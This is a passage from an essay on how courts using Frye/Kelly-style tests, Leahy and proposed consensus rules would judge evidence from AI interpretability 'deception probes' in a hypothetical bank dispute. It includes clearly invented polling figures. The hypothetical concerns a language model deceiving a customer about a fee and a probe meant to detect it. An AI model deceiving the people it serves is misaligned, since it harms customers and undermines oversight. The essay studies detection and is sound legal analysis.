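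The distinction matters in California because courts there need not repeat the full *Kelly* hearing once an appellate court has approved a technique. This makes sense for a blood test because human blood changes little between trials. But if an appellate court approved "deception probes" on evidence about one model, a later party could cite the decision to support a probe on an untested model. A court could prevent this by defining the technique to include a new blind test on each model version. *Kelly* already requires proof that the people who used a technique followed the correct procedures, so an expert who skipped the test would not meet that requirement.

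### *Leahy* and the case against counting heads

Once a court has fixed the claim, it must find out how many people accept it and how much each opinion should count. The main California authority is the state Supreme Court's *People v. Leahy* (1994), a drunk-driving case. A police officer had checked the driver for nystagmus, an involuntary jerking of the eyes that alcohol can cause. The driver had passed the other roadside tests. Prosecutors argued that police had used the eye test for more than 30 years and that the officer's own testimony was enough to support it. In a companion case, another officer testified to having "always been right" when comparing the eye test with later blood tests.

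The court disagreed, because an officer might be good at spotting the jerking without knowing how closely it tracks alcohol, what else can cause it or how often the test is wrong. On the ladder, the officers were competent to judge a low rung but were testifying about a high one. The court sent the case back for a hearing on whether scientists accepted the test, and added that once a published appellate decision had found that they did, officers could report their results without a scientist's help.

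The court also told trial judges to consider "the quality, as well as quantity" of the evidence on each side. It said a majority made up of people barely qualified to have an opinion was "of little value". It defined general acceptance as a consensus among a typical cross-section of the qualified scientific community.

The required size of the consensus is still unclear. An earlier California decision, which the court endorsed, required a "clear majority" of the community. Karnow, however, quotes a statement from *Leahy* that general acceptance does not require "even majority support", which is hard to reconcile with the court's own conclusion. As Karnow points out, the cases give no method for polling a community, and "typical cross-section" leaves open what counts as typical.

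Courts have several complaints about what some of them call "nose counting". Cole finds that most are really complaints about *Frye*, such as that new science has to wait too long for enough support. The one a *Frye* court has to answer is that better-qualified people should count for more. Cole regards *Leahy* as refining nose counting rather than rejecting it, because a judge can't find general acceptance without some kind of poll.

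It is hard to say who is better qualified to judge a method. A court could give more weight to people who know the method well, or to people far enough from it to have nothing to gain. Cole mentions both possibilities, which would favour nearly opposite groups in the case of interpretability.

Cole's own count lists the scientists and scholars who have taken a position in testimony, court briefs or published work. Because they put their reputations behind these statements, they should be more careful than they would be in answering a survey. But the count misses everyone who has read the studies, formed a view and never had a reason to publish it.

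### An invented poll

A made-up example shows how much the method of counting matters. Suppose a pollster asks everyone in three groups whether they accept that a certain probe detects deception in new kinds of conversation. These are the invented results:

| Group | Asked | Accept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Wider machine learning researchers | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
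| Methodologists, such as statisticians | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The same opinions yield different levels of acceptance depending on whom the court counts and how it weights them. If only practitioners count, 80% accept the claim. If the court pools everyone, 470 of 1,250 people accept it, or 37.6%. If it weights the three groups equally, the average is 43.3%. The court could also produce a majority by giving practitioners 46% of the weight and dividing the rest equally between the other two groups.

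The 30% acceptance rate among wider researchers may also be low because many of them have no view on the probe. If 600 of the 1,000 had never looked at it, acceptance among the other 400 would be 75%.

A court is more likely to see a sample than a full count. If a random poll of 100 people finds 60% acceptance, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096

or about 10 points either way. The true figure could plausibly be 50% or 70%, so the poll can't distinguish an even split from a clear majority. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 people, more than a small field may have. A small field does have one advantage. If the 100 people are half of a community of 200, the margin falls to about 7 points, because the pollster has already heard from so much of the community.

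The formula assumes that everyone in the sample replies, but most people invited to the best-known survey of AI researchers did not. If true acceptance is 30% but supporters are twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the poll result will be about 46%, and inviting more people won't correct the error.

### Cheng's Consensus Rule

In *The Consensus Rule*, the article Evans was answering, the legal scholar Cheng (2022) would give the scientific community's opinion more power than it has under *Frye*. Cheng argues that judges and jurors are not competent to decide whether a drug causes a disease, and that courts should instead ask them whether the scientific community believes it does.

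*Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024) explains why Cheng's rule differs from *Frye* more than it may seem to. Under *Frye*, a jury can disbelieve evidence from a generally accepted method, but Cheng's rule would require the jury to treat whatever the community believes as established. When scientists are divided, *Frye* excludes the evidence, whereas Cheng would leave the question to the jury, on the view that the legal system can't do much better than a coin flip in such cases. The bank could therefore do better under Cheng's rule than under *Frye* while researchers disagreed about its probe.

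The lawyer Nathan Schachtman predicted "endless litigation" over which community is relevant. He asked whether a court hearing a claim that a drug causes heart attacks should consult cardiologists or epidemiologists, and which of two heart associations it should believe.

A later post, Schachtman Law's *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule*, argues that a consensus can also be fragile or misreported. In 1997 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified crystalline silica, a mineral dust, as a known human carcinogen. A member of its working group later wrote that the group was not unanimous and would probably have reached no decision without the instruction to consider hazard rather than risk. Hazard means that a substance can cause cancer, while risk is how likely it is to do so at the exposures people actually have. Within months, according to the post, regulators were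 citing the decision as evidence of a lung cancer risk, which was a stronger claim than the one the group had accepted.

Schachtman Law's post also accuses Cheng of misreporting a consensus. Cheng had written that statisticians now consider the usual 5% significance threshold more distorting than helpful. The post replies that the statement Cheng cited did not say this, and that a task force of the American Statistical Association supported significance testing in 2021. Cheng has a doctorate in statistics, so if the criticism is right, even a well-informed witness can give a court the wrong idea of what a field believes.

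### The reply from Caudill, Collins and Evans

Caudill and colleagues answer that arguments about the community would be no more endless than the current arguments about the science. They would also let the parties challenge a claimed consensus, for example because it rests on suspect data. But they don't share Cheng's confidence that jurors can recognize a consensus when experts disagree about whether there is one.

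They would give that job to the judge, in a hearing before the trial. Scientists would testify about what their field believes rather than what they personally think. If the judge found a strong consensus, the jury would have to follow it. If the consensus was partial, the judge would describe where each community stood and how much weight its witnesses deserved. If there was no consensus, the ordinary *Daubert* rules would apply.

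Caudill and colleagues expect judges to improve with practice. They rely partly on a study of judges in Helsinki who heard many brain injury cases and learned to compare what the experts said about one another's standing. They acknowledge that American judges deal with many more fields and can't get to know each one as well. A judge in the bank's case would probably never have heard from an interpretability researcher before.

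To help, they list seven factors for the judge to consider:

- whether the witness knows the community, either as a member or from studying it
- what the witness says about the opposing expert's standing in the field
- whether the witness has identified the relevant community
- whether the witness used a recognized method to measure consensus
- whether reports, systematic reviews or consensus statements support the witness
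- whether the consensus is a product of bias, or of political or economic interests
- whether someone has manufactured the disagreement

One recognized way to measure consensus is to map which papers cite which and calculate the network's modularity, a measure of how sharply it divides into camps. In a simple version, modularity is the share of citations that stay within a camp minus the share expected by chance. With two camps of equal size, chance would keep 50% of citations within a camp, so modularity is 0.4 if 90% stay within a camp and 0.05 if 55% do. A fall in modularity over time suggests that a consensus is forming.

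The method assumes that most citations express agreement. That would be wrong for the disputes over attention and DAS, where each side cited the other to disagree. Low modularity also can't show which claim the researchers have agreed on.

The third factor causes the most trouble. Caudill and colleagues say that a consensus in one relevant field would bind the jury unless the other side could show that the consensus was biased or a fringe view. If interpretability researchers agreed that a low score ruled out deception while statisticians remained divided, the jury might have to accept the researchers' conclusion. The factor about bias would then be the court's main protection against a field validating its own methods.

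Caudill and colleagues' own example of shaken baby syndrome shows that Schachtman's worry is reasonable. They treat it as an easy case, in which an overwhelming majority of paediatric specialists accept the diagnosis and a judge should tell the jury to follow them. A year later, New Jersey's highest court included biomechanical engineers in the relevant community and excluded testimony on the diagnosis. The judges could not have used the list to decide which community to choose.

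### Judges who assess reliability themselves

Some of these problems would disappear if judges examined the method directly, as *Daubert* requires federal judges to do. Schachtman Law's *Manufacturing Consensus* prefers this approach. It objects that Cheng and Caudill would turn courts into "nose counters", and that many lawsuits begin before any consensus exists. The bank's case could easily be one of them. Where judges can't follow the science, it recommends specialist courts like those that already hear patent and vaccine cases.

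*Frye* courts start from the opposite view. In a case about the same eye test as *Leahy*, the Illinois Supreme Court repeated that trial judges in Illinois do not have to examine reliability separately, because it is "subsumed" in general acceptance. As Cole describes the theory, the judge does not even need to know why scientists hold their opinions.

Schachtman's main example of a misleading consensus also shows a weakness in relying on judges. In 2007 a prominent medical journal published an analysis linking the diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks. Lawsuits followed almost at once, and an advisory committee recommended stronger warnings. According to Schachtman's post, a large clinical trial cleared the drug in 2009, but the judge in a 2011 ruling still declined to look closely at the flaws in the first analysis. The judge had the power to examine the evidence under *Daubert*, but that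 did not prevent the mistake Schachtman describes.

A judge could partly evaluate a deception probe without polling researchers. Anyone can understand that a probe missed 12 of 300 deceptive answers, and that this is too many if the expert wants to rule deception out. A survey showing that researchers trust the probe should not outweigh that result. The judge would still need researchers' opinions on whether the test was realistic, but asking only about that would make it easier to decide whose opinions were relevant.

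### What a survey would have to ask

A 1999 FBI survey is an example of how not to measure acceptance. Before a *Daubert* hearing on fingerprints, the FBI sent the survey to the fingerprint units of 53 police agencies. All 49 that answered the key question accepted that fingerprints are unique and permanent. The cover letter, which Cole reprints in part, began "The FBI needs your immediate help!" and warned of possible harm to everyone in law enforcement if the court was not convinced. Only those who answered "no" had to attach an explanation. The survey reached only police employees, and it asked about uniqueness rather than accuracy.

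A federal appeals court relied on the survey anyway. The highest court in Massachusetts was also impressed by it, and excluded a less common technique, which matches several partial prints together, partly because nobody had presented a similar survey for it. A survey of 18 examiners did exist, and ten of them had accepted the technique, although no published study had yet measured whether it worked.

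Researchers have run better surveys on the polygraph, but its supporters and opponents still got opposite results, largely because they defined the scientific community differently. Even a survey with good questions is therefore unreliable if one side chooses whom to ask.

A useful survey about the bank's probe would have a separate question for each claim on the ladder, and would specify the model version, the kind of conversation and the threshold. If the question were only whether "deception probes are reliable", respondents could each have a different claim in mind. Some questions should require a numerical estimate, such as how many out of 100 answers in which this model deceived a customer about a fee would score below the expert's threshold. A researcher who estimates 2 and another who estimates 30 might both tick "accept" if that were the only choice offered.

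The survey should also ask whether respondents have read the test results, have used the method, or earn anything from it or from a competing one. "I have not studied this" should be an answer option. The pollster should report each group separately, so that a judge who sees 37.6% can also see the 80%, 30% and 20% behind it. It would help if someone independent of both the bank and the customer chose the sample, published the questions in advance, and followed up with some non-respondents to find out whether their views differed.

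The best-known survey of AI researchers did not cover probes, so it can't be used to measure their acceptance. Karnow, who raises the problem of polling the community, cites no survey of the community's views on interpretability methods. A lawyer who found one would have to check its date as well as its questions, since a poll about SAEs from February 2025 could have been out of date by the end of March.
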